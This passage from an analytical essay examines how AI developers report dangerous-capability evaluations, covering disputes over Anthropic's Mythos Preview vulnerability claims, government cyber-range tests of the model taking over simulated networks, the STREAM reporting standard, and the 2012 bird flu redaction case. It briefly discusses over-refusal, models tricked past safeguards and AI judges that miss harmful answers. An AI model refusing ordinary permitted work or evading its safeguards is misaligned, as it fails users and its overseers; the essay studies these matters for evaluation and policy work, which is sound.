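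But the 94.2% doesn't necessarily apply to the 31,590 candidates that outside firms had not reviewed. Anthropic gives priority to severe flaws, so the reviewed group is again not a random sample. The firms also count a flaw as valid even if someone had already reported it or its maintainer sees no need to fix it. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside check, some because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact than the number of valid findings, though a slow one.

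Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave several reasons for the small number of patches in May. Many reports were only a few weeks old, some maintainers fixed flaws without announcing it, and others were so overloaded that they asked Anthropic to slow down. The later increase from 97 patches to 629 supports the first explanation. It also shows that maintainers have accepted hundreds of the findings as worth fixing, which is better evidence than any percentage from Anthropic's contractors. But the November counts also cover other Claude models, so Mythos Preview may not have found every patched flaw.

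### How many of the flaws were severe?

The model's severity grades were less reliable than a small sample had suggested in April. In its May update, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had graded 6,202 flaws in open-source software as high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, had assessed 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 to be real, but confirmed only 1,094, or 62.4% of those assessed, as high or critical. At April's 89% agreement rate, they would have confirmed at least 1,559.

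"Thousands" is probably still accurate after this correction. To reach 2,000 severe flaws, the reviewers would need to confirm another 906 of the 4,450 they had not yet assessed, or about one in five. They had been confirming three in five, so the total would fall short only if the unreviewed flaws were far less serious than the reviewed ones.

That calculation covers the flaws Anthropic had found by late May, because outsiders cannot tell how many it had found by 7 April. The April claim also included flaws in commercial software. Anthropic said in May that its partners had found more than ten thousand severe flaws in their own products, but most of that total came from companies whose records are private. Anthropic gave a few examples, such as 400 severe flaws at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. The claim of more than a thousand additional critical flaws also remains unresolved,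 because the published review of those 1,752 findings combined the critical and high grades.

In September, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws, compared the ledger with Anthropic's public statements. He found 2,736 entries, of which 202 were fixed and 245 withdrawn (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). He said this made him question Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of reviewed findings were valid.

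The comparison is striking but doesn't refute that claim. The withdrawn entries were 9% of the ledger, and another 2,096 entries had gone to maintainers with no fix recorded. An entry can presumably be withdrawn as soon as someone spots a problem with it, while a fix takes work, so withdrawals may be recorded sooner than fixes. But findings in the ledger had often already passed a review, so some withdrawn entries may be mistakes that the reviewers missed. Anthropic would need to publish its reason for each withdrawal to settle the matter.

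Garrity's comparison of severity grades is more damaging. Among findings that both the model and the maintainers graded, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. Maintainers know how people use their software, so they can recognise a flaw that looks alarming but is almost impossible to reach. They may also be inclined to play down faults in their own work, but the outside firms had no such motive and also downgraded many of the model's findings in May.

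Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws at the time, more than twice the number marked as fixed in its ledger. Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk. In 18 cases, the maintainer had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. VulnCheck benefits commercially when people doubt other sources of data on software flaws, but readers can check Garrity's counts because Anthropic had made the ledger public. Garrity considers AI very valuable for finding flaws.

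### Schneier's and Stenberg's criticisms

Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem. He found it strange that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws. Anthropic's explanation of the delays addresses part of this concern, and the later patches address more of it. Schneier also called the common belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws "just not true". A reader, Chris Drake, replied that Schneier couldn't say so without the same unpublished data. Drake was right that the missing data also limits sceptics, although people can test other models on flaws that are already public.

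Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free data-transfer program installed in billions of devices. Someone with access to Mythos scanned curl's code for him and sent him a report of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the curl security team accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others were false alarms, and the fourth was a bug with no security consequences. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing".

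One accepted report out of five is far below the 90% or so that Anthropic's reviewers were finding, but curl is only one program, as Stenberg pointed out. It was also an unusually hard test, because the easier flaws were gone after other AI tools had prompted two to three hundred fixes over the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg praised the report's explanations of about twenty other bugs and said that modern AI tools are much better at finding flaws than older tools.

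A few weeks later, Stenberg wrote in his *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that curl had a record twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, correcting people who had taken his result as proof that there was almost nothing left to find. The reports came from all kinds of people, many of whom now used AI. Unless most of the flaws were introduced after the Mythos scan, the scan missed several that other people found. This supports Stenberg's view that Mythos was not far ahead of other tools, at least on curl. The number of flaws also supports Anthropic's wider warning that AI was uncovering them faster than volunteers could comfortably handle. Stenberg was spending almost all his days on security reports, and his wife had begun to worry about his hours.

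### Whether cheaper models find the same flaws

If much cheaper models can find the same flaws, keeping Mythos from the public gives defenders less of a head start. AISLE, a competitor in this field, gave small models the relevant pieces of code for several flaws that Anthropic had showcased. According to AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, all eight models it tried spotted the best-known flaw, in the operating system FreeBSD.

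The test left out much of the work of finding vulnerabilities. A commenter in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared it to telling a needle from a single straw, when the real task is to find the needle in a haystack. The commenter added that the models had raised false alarms in 12 of 18 cases.

False alarms matter much more in a whole program than in a short test. Suppose a program has 1,000 files, five of which contain a serious flaw, and a model flags all five but also two thirds of the harmless files. It produces 668 warnings, of which fewer than 1% are real, so a maintainer might have to read more than a hundred warnings to reach the first real one.

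AISLE responded with a second test, described in *System Over Model*, in which its software searched FreeBSD's code without being given hand-picked pieces. Small models again found the flaw. *System Over Model, Tested*, an outside attempt to repeat this on about 50 files, largely confirmed both the result and the objection, since the models found the flaw but the software passed on so many false alarms that the real one was easy to miss.

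Other tests of whether public models can find the flaws Mythos found had mixed results. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested models on six flaws linked to Mythos and told each model which file to examine. Claude Opus 4.7, a strong public model, found one of the six, and only once. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, submitted many candidates and found none. But *Code-Augur* (2026) describes software that guides a model through code. With a freely downloadable Chinese model, the software took just over two hours and $1.39 to find a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL that Mythos had reported first.

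The $1.39 is the cost of one successful search for a flaw that researchers already knew was there. Carlini and colleagues gave the same kind of figure for the OpenBSD flaw, which Mythos found in a run costing under $50, but they warned that the number makes sense only with hindsight, because nobody knew in advance which run would succeed. The whole search of about a thousand runs cost nearly $20,000. In a fair comparison, researchers would give both models the same budget and the same unfamiliar programs, then count the real flaws and the false alarms.

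*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence in June. The number of severe flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI noted that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if companies had spent as much on the search, and Anthropic was providing up to $100 million in credits for using its models. Epoch AI judged that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was unclear and probably came mostly from fewer false alarms and better severity grades. Garrity's later figures cast doubt on the better severity grades, or at least show how far the model's grades still were from the maintainers' own.

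The evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead of other models is stronger for writing exploits than for finding flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security tests and estimated that the model was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) quotes scores from one of those tests, ExploitBench, of 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8. Critics who said that other models could find the same flaws therefore didn't address Anthropic's claim about writing exploits.

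### The UK government's own test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests of the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises that required it to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden item. No model could complete any of these exercises before April 2025.

The Institute also built a simulated company network for models to attack. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the Institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. When the Institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview in May, it finished in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10 (AI Security Institute). With so few attempts, luck could account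 for the difference between 6 and 3. The newer version also completed a second network, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

The Institute's results are the best independent support for Anthropic's claim that the model was dangerous, because the Institute designed the tests and published the counts. But the simulated networks had no defenders watching for intruders, and the tests did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The Institute therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system, such as a large bank's. The tests also could not show how many flaws Anthropic had found in real software, or how severe they were.

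### Did the response depend on the doubtful claims?

Bessent and Powell could justify a meeting without an exact number of flaws. Half as many would still have been a good reason for banks to check their systems, and a warning takes little effort. Doubt about whether Mythos was unique strengthens the case, if anything, because if it was not, banks already faced the same danger from models that criminals could use. The officials did rely on the claim that the model could attack real systems. The Institute later confirmed this for weakly defended networks but not for networks like the banks' own.

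The executive order is also hard to blame on an inflated count. Early access for government testers is useful whether a company has overstated or understated what its model can do. The clearing house addresses the best-supported part of Anthropic's account, that people were finding flaws much faster than they could repair them. The missing data distorted policy only if officials would have acted differently with it, which seems unlikely for both the meeting and the order. CSIS criticized the order for doing too little.

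By late June the Commerce Department had taken a harsher step, imposing export controls on Mythos and on Fable, its consumer equivalent, and Anthropic was negotiating to bring both back online. This step is more difficult to judge because Mueller gave the reason only as national security concerns. If officials feared the model's skill at writing exploits, they had good evidence, including the Institute's tests. If they believed that no other model could find such flaws, they were relying on the weakest part of the case, and the controls would have delayed defenders who wanted to use Mythos without stopping attackers from using another model.

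## The case for full disclosure, and what a public report should contain

Anthropic made its ledger public, which allowed Patrick Garrity to show how often software maintainers disagreed with the company's severity grades. Under *full disclosure*, a developer would publish every dangerous-capability finding with all its supporting data, so anyone could make such checks. The argument for this policy is that people find errors only when they can repeat one another's work, that defenders need details, and that secrecy favours whoever holds the data.

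### Who finds the errors

Outsiders have found large errors by repeating developers' tests. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, describes some cybersecurity tests that Meta ran with poor *elicitation*, meaning the prompts, tools and extra attempts that evaluators use to bring out a model's full ability. Other researchers could discover this only because they had the tests. When they reran them with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman does not think the model was dangerous, but Meta's results gave no good reason to rule out that possibility.

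Developers also correct some of their own results. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, based on one attempt at each task. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. The increase is unsurprising, because a model that succeeds 15% of the time has about a 73% chance (1 − 0.85⁸) of succeeding at least once in eight independent attempts. The higher score is more relevant if a user can easily tell which attempt worked.

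People can also challenge a result without repeating the test or needing all the data, as Gary Marcus did with OpenAI's published scores and Kevin Beaumont did with the ransomware paper's sources.

### Defenders, and the party that holds the data

McCaslin and colleagues argue that published results give governments and others time to prepare for new dangers. They consider this especially important for open models, because a developer often cannot take back a model that people have downloaded.

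But few defenders need everything. A hospital worried about hackers needs the addresses of the hackers' servers and a patch for the flaw they are using, but it has no use for the answers to a biology test. Defenders' needs are a good reason to publish whatever they can act on. Private sharing, as with the GTG-1002 indicators, meets only some of those needs.

Examples from other industries support the claim about secrecy. McCaslin and colleagues recall that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. Publishing those data would have warned doctors. Full disclosure would have helped less at Volkswagen, because the company manipulated its emissions tests and publishing every number would have spread false data. Someone outside the company had to be able to test the cars.

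A company can also mislead readers without hiding or faking anything. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* gives the example of PaLM, a Google model that people now generally consider worse than OpenAI's earlier GPT-3.5 for most purposes. A reader who trusted the press release would have concluded otherwise. One reason is that the comparison depended on how people prompted the models. Asking a model to reason step by step usually helps, but it often made PaLM worse. Asterisk notes that such exaggeration need not be deliberate, because a model's performance is hard to measure. Publishing the prompts and all the results would let readers compare the models themselves.

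### How publication can spoil a test

*Contamination* occurs when published test questions end up in a later model's training data. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a model can solve 60% of questions of that kind. If it has memorised 30 of the test's answers, it will get those 30 questions right and about 42 of the other 70, for a score of about 72%.

Contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is if the test measures dangerous knowledge, but safer than it is if the test measures whether the model refuses dangerous requests, because the model may have learned to refuse only the requests in the test.

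The AAIMES Network suggests using unpublished questions as a control. If the evaluators in the example had published 50 questions, including all 30 that the model memorised, the model would score 84% on the published half and 60% on the private half, and the gap would reveal the contamination. The Network warns that evaluators may have to withhold a large share of a test, because developers can use the published questions to generate similar ones for training.

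A model with access to the internet can also find leaked answers during a test. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports 11 unintended solutions in BrowseComp, a test of web research. When Anthropic reran those problems with the leaks removed, the model still solved eight, and its overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Because Anthropic published the correction, readers can see that the leaks had little effect on the score.

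Developers have reason to keep test questions private to prevent contamination, but this does not justify withholding the number of questions, the scores or their uncertainty. Hazardous data are a more serious obstacle to full disclosure. A test about biological weapons may contain correct answers to questions about making them, and criminals would learn from a full record of how testers got past a model's safeguards how to do the same. Requiring developers to publish everything would therefore be reckless. The usual alternative is to require a minimum set of information in every public report.

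### The STREAM standard

McCaslin and colleagues developed their standard, STREAM, with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It covers reports on chemical and biological *benchmarks*, which are sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

- the threat that the test addresses
- how people built and graded the test
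- how they elicited the model's abilities
- the model's results
- the human or other comparison
- how the developer interpreted the results

A report earns one point for each criterion it fully satisfies and half a point for each one where it meets only a stated minimum. Some criteria do not apply to every test. Those about human graders, for instance, are irrelevant to a multiple-choice test. If 20 criteria apply and a report satisfies six fully and five partially, it earns 6 + 2.5 = 8.5 points out of 20.

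The report itself has to contain the information, even if readers could find it elsewhere. A developer can leave out hazardous details without losing points if the report includes an independent body's statement about them.

The points measure how informative a report is. A developer could run a bad test, describe its faults honestly and get full marks, so a high score does not mean the model is safe.

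The AAIMES Network's guidance, from Canada's AI Safety Institute, is shorter and applies to all kinds of AI tests. It adds a requirement to disclose conflicts of interest. Together, STREAM and the Canadian guidance cover everything a reader would need to interpret the headline from the invented trial.

### What the test was for and how it worked

A report should begin with the purpose of the test and the threat it addresses. STREAM recommends stating who might misuse the model, what they would do and which of the model's abilities would help them. Its sample text describes a small group whose members have no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. Evidence that a model helps a trained virologist would be of little use in assessing that threat.

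A test's title is not enough to show what it measures. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives the example of "Bioweapons knowledge questions", a private 33-question test in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. Readers cannot tell whether the model had to recall facts or make a plan. Publishing one sample question with the sensitive words blacked out would settle this and do little to contaminate the rest of the test.

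The report should then explain the test method, because small changes to it can alter the result. OpenAI tested its o3 model on the Virology Capabilities Test, in which models troubleshoot laboratory problems. In the version OpenAI used, the model picks one correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended making the model identify all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

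The harder version leaves less room for lucky guesses. A random guess succeeds one time in five when exactly one of five options is correct, but only one time in 31 when any non-empty combination of them could be correct. SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have mentioned it. Although the two versions had slightly different questions, a reader who saw only the first result would have missed a probable improvement in the model.

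Readers also need to know who or what graded the answers, because developers often use another AI model as the judge. In a paper published on 13 November 2026, Anthropic warned that such judges may overlook harmful information and favour longer answers, according to Business Standard. A model might grade an answer as safe because it includes a warning, even if dangerous instructions follow. Under STREAM, a report should therefore state whether anyone compared the automated grades with those of human experts, and how often the two agreed.

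The model's version and settings matter as much as the questions. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24 on part of a test of AI research, up from 0.21 for Sonnet 3.6. But METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. Anthropic said the scores were not directly comparable, but Stein-Perlman complains that it did not explain why. He suspects Anthropic's elicitation was worse than METR's. A list of the tools, time limits and number of attempts would have helped readers to judge.

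### Sample size and uncertainty

The interval that the AAIMES Network wants with each score depends on the sample size. For its example of 83 correct answers out of 100, Wilson's formula, a standard method that works better than the simple one for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%, gives the same range as the Network. For a success rate *p*, a sample of *n* questions and *z* = 1.96:

- Interval: [*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)
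- For 83 out of 100: (0.849 ± 0.076) / 1.038, or about 74% to 89%

With 830 correct answers out of 1,000, the interval would narrow to about 81% to 85%.

The Network then imagines a second model that gets 87 out of 100. The intervals overlap, so the difference may be luck. Overlapping intervals do not always mean that, especially when both models answer the same questions. In that case it is better to look at the questions on which they differ. If the second model got everything right that the first did, plus four more, there are four such questions. The chance that all four would favour the same model if the two were equally good is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or one in eight. That is too high to conclude that the second model is better.

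A report should also state how many times the evaluators ran the test. McCaslin and colleagues expect the average and best scores to be the most informative in most cases, because even one dangerous answer can matter. The best score from 50 runs will usually be higher than the best from five, so readers can't interpret a best score without knowing the number of runs.

### Human comparison, limits and conflicts of interest

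A score means little without something to compare it with. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model with earlier Gemini models on six chemical and biological tests, so readers could see that it had improved. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. The model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error of their scores on the other three. This comparison makes the results look much more worrying, though it is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of one test than the model did.

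The report should describe the people a model is compared with as carefully as the model itself, including how many there were, what they knew, how long they had, and whether they had an incentive to try hard. If they were tired experts with only ten minutes and no internet, almost any model would look dangerous by comparison. If there is no human comparison, STREAM asks the developer to explain why and to offer another way to interpret the score.

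A developer should also state what its test cannot show, and who ran it. The AAIMES Network wants evaluators to disclose any relationship with the company whose model they test. But *Audit Cards* (2025), a review of existing evaluation reports, found that most omitted the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model.

### What would have changed the conclusion

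If a developer explains what a score means only after the test, it can always find an interpretation that suits it. STREAM therefore asks developers to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion and whether they told anyone before the test. In its sample text, the developer registers in advance that a score below 60% will be strong evidence that the model lacks a dangerous skill. A higher score will be only weak evidence that the model has the skill, because the test is much easier than real laboratory work.

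Stein-Perlman found a case where Anthropic seems to have changed how it interpreted a test. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic called one of its biology tests saturated and said it no longer considered the test a valid way to rule out danger. In its report on Claude 4, Anthropic said the new models were below the test's threshold and did not mention its earlier doubts. There may have been a good reason for the change, but the report did not give one.

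Some developers prefer to weigh many kinds of evidence together, which makes it hard to fix a rule in advance. Reed and colleagues accept this and suggest that developers publish an example of the results that would raise their estimate of the risk, which they could revise as they learn more. Readers would then at least be able to see any revision.

### Results before and after safeguards

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block harmful answers. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that a report should give results both without these safeguards and with them. The results without safeguards are an estimate of what a criminal could do after stealing the model or tricking it into ignoring its training. The results with safeguards are an estimate of how easily an ordinary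 user could get harmful help. Each combination calls for a different response:

| | With safeguards, it usually refuses | With safeguards, it often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Little dangerous ability without safeguards** | Probably safe to release, even for download | Probably safe for now, but the next model will need better safeguards |
| **Substantial dangerous ability without safeguards** | Possibly safe on the company's own servers, but not for download | Unsafe to release |

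Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four models that are now obsolete. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated ability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that seemed harmless enough for the models to answer. They then turned some of the questions into 39 openly dangerous requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70% to 75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half the dangerous requests and o1 with 10% to 15%. A report that gave only the knowledge scores would have made the two models look equally risky.

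The verdict depends on the limits chosen. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, uses limits of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, which it describes as arbitrary. Under these limits, GPT-4o is a serious concern. If 80% were an acceptable level of knowledge, all four models might have been fit to release, although GPT-4o would still have needed better safeguards.

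One objection is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety. If a model has no dangerous capabilities, it hardly matters whether it refuses harmful requests. Bowen and colleagues reply that the refusal rate shows whether the same safeguards are likely to work on a more capable successor. They acknowledge that a version made without safeguards is worth stealing, so the developer has to guard it closely.

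Removing safeguards does not always reveal a model's full ability. McCaslin and colleagues point out that o1 did better on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them, perhaps because the training that removed its refusals also damaged its skills. A developer can detect this by testing both versions.

Refusal rates can also be misleading if evaluators make only one request at a time. Suppose a model gives harmful help in response to each message with an independent probability of 1%. Testing single messages will show a 1% failure rate, but the chance of at least one failure in a 20-message conversation is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. In its November paper, Anthropic recommended simulating whole conversations and failing the model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. It also wanted developers to count unnecessary refusals, since a model that refuses every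 biology question would get a perfect safety score but be useless to a doctor.

### How real reports measure up

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available. All three predate the standard, so the companies could not have followed it.

OpenAI's report on o3 at least partially met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one biology test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's at most 5 of 19. These counts are generous because they include partial answers, which earn half a point each, so 11 criteria could be worth anywhere from 5.5 to 11 points.

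Much of the missing information would have been easy to add. Of the 23 criteria in the overall comparison, 16 were met at least partially by one or more reports, and eight of those were met fully. No report even partially met the other seven, which include giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full and stating what would have changed the conclusion.

All three auditors had helped to write STREAM, so they may be more attached to its criteria than other readers would be. As precautions, two of them graded most of the tests separately, all three discussed the disagreements, and they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. They had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and reports from 2026 might well score higher.

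*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a much larger survey of AI tests in general, collected more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold in about half the cases. Most of these tests have nothing to do with weapons or hacking, and a database may lack a setting that the developer published elsewhere. But the disagreements suggest that a score from a single source deserves some caution.

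A report that gave only numbers would not satisfy Stein-Perlman, whose main complaint about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in June 2025 was that they did not explain why their results showed that their models were safe. For example, OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, and o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. OpenAI did not say why it thought o3 fell short of the danger level or what score would have changed its mind.

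A commenter defended the high thresholds by arguing that these tests do not require a model to remember and learn over a long project, so even an excellent score may not mean much in practice. That may be right, but a company with this view could explain it in a paragraph. Stein-Perlman admits that he picked his examples of poor elicitation selectively, because outsiders lack the information for a systematic study. In these cases the missing explanation would more likely cause complacency than a false alarm, since each company was presenting impressive scores as evidence that a model was safe enough.

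The companies' safety frameworks, the policies that describe how they will manage severe risks, do little to supply the missing thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 of these frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" without a measurable definition. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The grades cover only written commitments, and a company may be more careful in practice than its policy requires.

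There are signs of improvement. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examines part of an Anthropic risk report, METR had no complaint about how the company presented the available evidence. But METR thought the argument neglected the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. This criticism is more useful than a complaint about missing data, and METR could make it because Anthropic had set out its reasoning.

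Anthropic's paper of November 2026 recommends that developers begin with a clearly defined question and distinguish tests that observe how a model behaves from tests that measure the effect of a change. This distinction matters for claims about uplift, because a high score on a biology test is only an observation of the model's behavior.

### The headline, rewritten

STREAM does not yet fully cover trials with human participants, but most of its criteria apply to them. The company in the invented trial could replace "the model doubles success" with a report like this:

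> We tested whether our model (version 4.2, with its safeguards switched off) helps untrained people carry out one laboratory step in making a biological weapon. We randomly assigned 100 novices to two groups of 50 and gave them two days to complete a harmless procedure that requires similar skills. Ten succeeded with internet search alone and 20 with search and the model, a difference of 20 percentage points (95% interval: 2 to 38). This was the only main outcome we measured. The trial covers one step and does not show that a novice could make a weapon. Some people in the search group may have used other chatbots. We have not repeated the trial with the safeguards on. Our own staff ran the trial. The national AI institute has examined the procedure, settings and records, and confirms our counts. We told the institute beforehand that we would strengthen our safeguards if the difference was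 at least 10 points and the interval was above zero. With two fewer successes in the model group, the result would not have met this standard.

A legislator who reads this report can see that the effect might be tiny or very large, and that the company nearly made a different decision. The report does not name the procedure or reproduce any of the model's advice, so a criminal would learn little more from it than from the original headline. But another laboratory could not repeat the trial from this description, and the public would have to trust the institute's word about the records.

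## The case for withholding details, and sharing them with vetted readers

The rewritten headline is an example of *withholding*, in which a developer publishes a finding but keeps some of its data private or shows it only to vetted readers. The argument for withholding is that some details help attackers more than defenders, that publication can't be undone, and that it takes only one publisher to make the details public. A developer in doubt should therefore withhold them.

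The case for withholding has to be made separately for each detail, because the idea of an information hazard doesn't justify withholding on its own. Bostrom catalogued ways that true information can cause harm, but deliberately left open how serious those harms are compared with the benefits of publishing.

### How much a detail adds

Bostrom distinguishes a *data hazard*, where the risk comes from specific data such as the genetic sequence of a lethal germ, from an *idea hazard*, where a general idea is enough to create the risk. Withholding data does not prevent an idea hazard. For example, once one country had shown that a nuclear bomb was possible, others knew that the attempt could succeed.

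The harm from releasing data depends on what they add to what an attacker could find anyway. Suppose that publishing a laboratory protocol would be worth $10 million to defenders, and that an attack would cost $20 billion. Publication does more harm than good if it raises the chance of an attack by more than this amount:

- 10 million / 20 billion = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000

Nobody can measure such a small change in the chance of an attack, so neither those who want to publish a detail nor those who want to withhold it can prove their case. If the possible harm is large enough, the argument for secrecy could justify withholding almost anything, as in Pascal's mugging. The best protection against this is to apply the argument to one detail at a time. For example, knowing that a trial had 50 people in each group wouldn't help a poisoner, so the deadliness of the poison is no reason to withhold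 that number.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of experts that advises the US government, had to make such judgements about research on bird flu. NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012) lists four signs that a result may need restricted publication:

- it could cause substantial harm
- the harm could come soon
- countermeasures are missing or inadequate
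- someone could misuse the result with little further information and with skills and materials that are easy to get

The board added that one of these features could outweigh the others, and that applying them takes judgement. The features still help classify the data from the invented trial. The counts of 10 and 20 successes lack the fourth feature because an attacker can't use them. The laboratory protocol might have all four if it closely resembled the dangerous step.

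### Whether a secret lasts

A company that withholds a dangerous detail today can still choose to publish it next year, but it keeps that choice only if nobody else publishes first. Suppose ten teams know the detail, and each independently has a 5% chance of publishing it. The chance that at least one of them will is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Someone who favours secrecy can use this result to argue that every team should be more cautious than its own judgement suggests, because the least cautious team decides for all of them. A sceptic can reply that one team's restraint achieves very little, because if one of the ten decides never to publish, the chance of publication falls only from 40% to 37%.

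Secrecy works better when few people have the information. If two teams have it, the chance that it gets published is about 10%. The records of a company's own tests may be known only to its staff, so the company has a good chance of keeping them secret. It is less able to keep a dangerous ability secret if other researchers could discover it by testing the same model.

### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

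By 2011, two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study how flu spreads among people. H5N1 rarely infects humans but is often deadly when it does. By May 2012, the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 604 human cases, 357 of them fatal, according to *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a report for Congress (Gottron and Shea, 2012). Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, submitted his team's paper to the journal *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, submitted his to *Nature*.

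The NSABB reviewed both papers that autumn and, for the first time in its history, recommended redaction. It said the journals should publish the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments, according to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), issued on 20 December. The government passed this on as non-binding advice and promised to work on a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need for them.

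That promise mattered because different readers needed different parts of the papers. A health minister deciding whether to buy more vaccine needed to know that H5N1 could evolve to spread between mammals. Scientists tracking the virus in poultry needed to know which mutations to look for. The journals' editors agreed to consider redaction only if the relevant researchers could still get the full results.

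Nobody set up such a system in time. In February 2012 a WHO meeting, attended mostly by flu researchers, opposed redaction. CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota, reported that the group's main reason was the difficulty of quickly finding a lawful way to share the details. When the NSABB asked the government about its progress in March, officials had not yet found a suitable mechanism.

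On 30 March, after two days of meetings, the board reversed its advice. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper, and by 12 votes to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further clarification. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons: the revised papers did not seem to allow misuse in the near term, knowledge of the mutations could help scientists monitor the virus, and secrecy could damage the international cooperation that pandemic preparation depends on.

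The board did not list the lack of a sharing system among its reasons for the reversal, although it called the need for one "critical". The evidence that this lack influenced the vote comes from *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, a *Nature* article reprinted in Scientific American. NIH's director, Francis Collins, told the board that legal obstacles made it impossible to set up selective sharing quickly. Redaction was then "effectively off the table", so members had to choose between publishing a paper in full and not publishing it at all. Several of them, including the acting chair, Paul Keim, said afterwards that they would still have preferred controlled access.

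In April, Collins (2012) accepted the new advice in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June. Gottron and Shea report that *Nature*'s editors also announced that they would not consider redacting key details or limiting access to them in future.

### What the bird flu case says about secrecy

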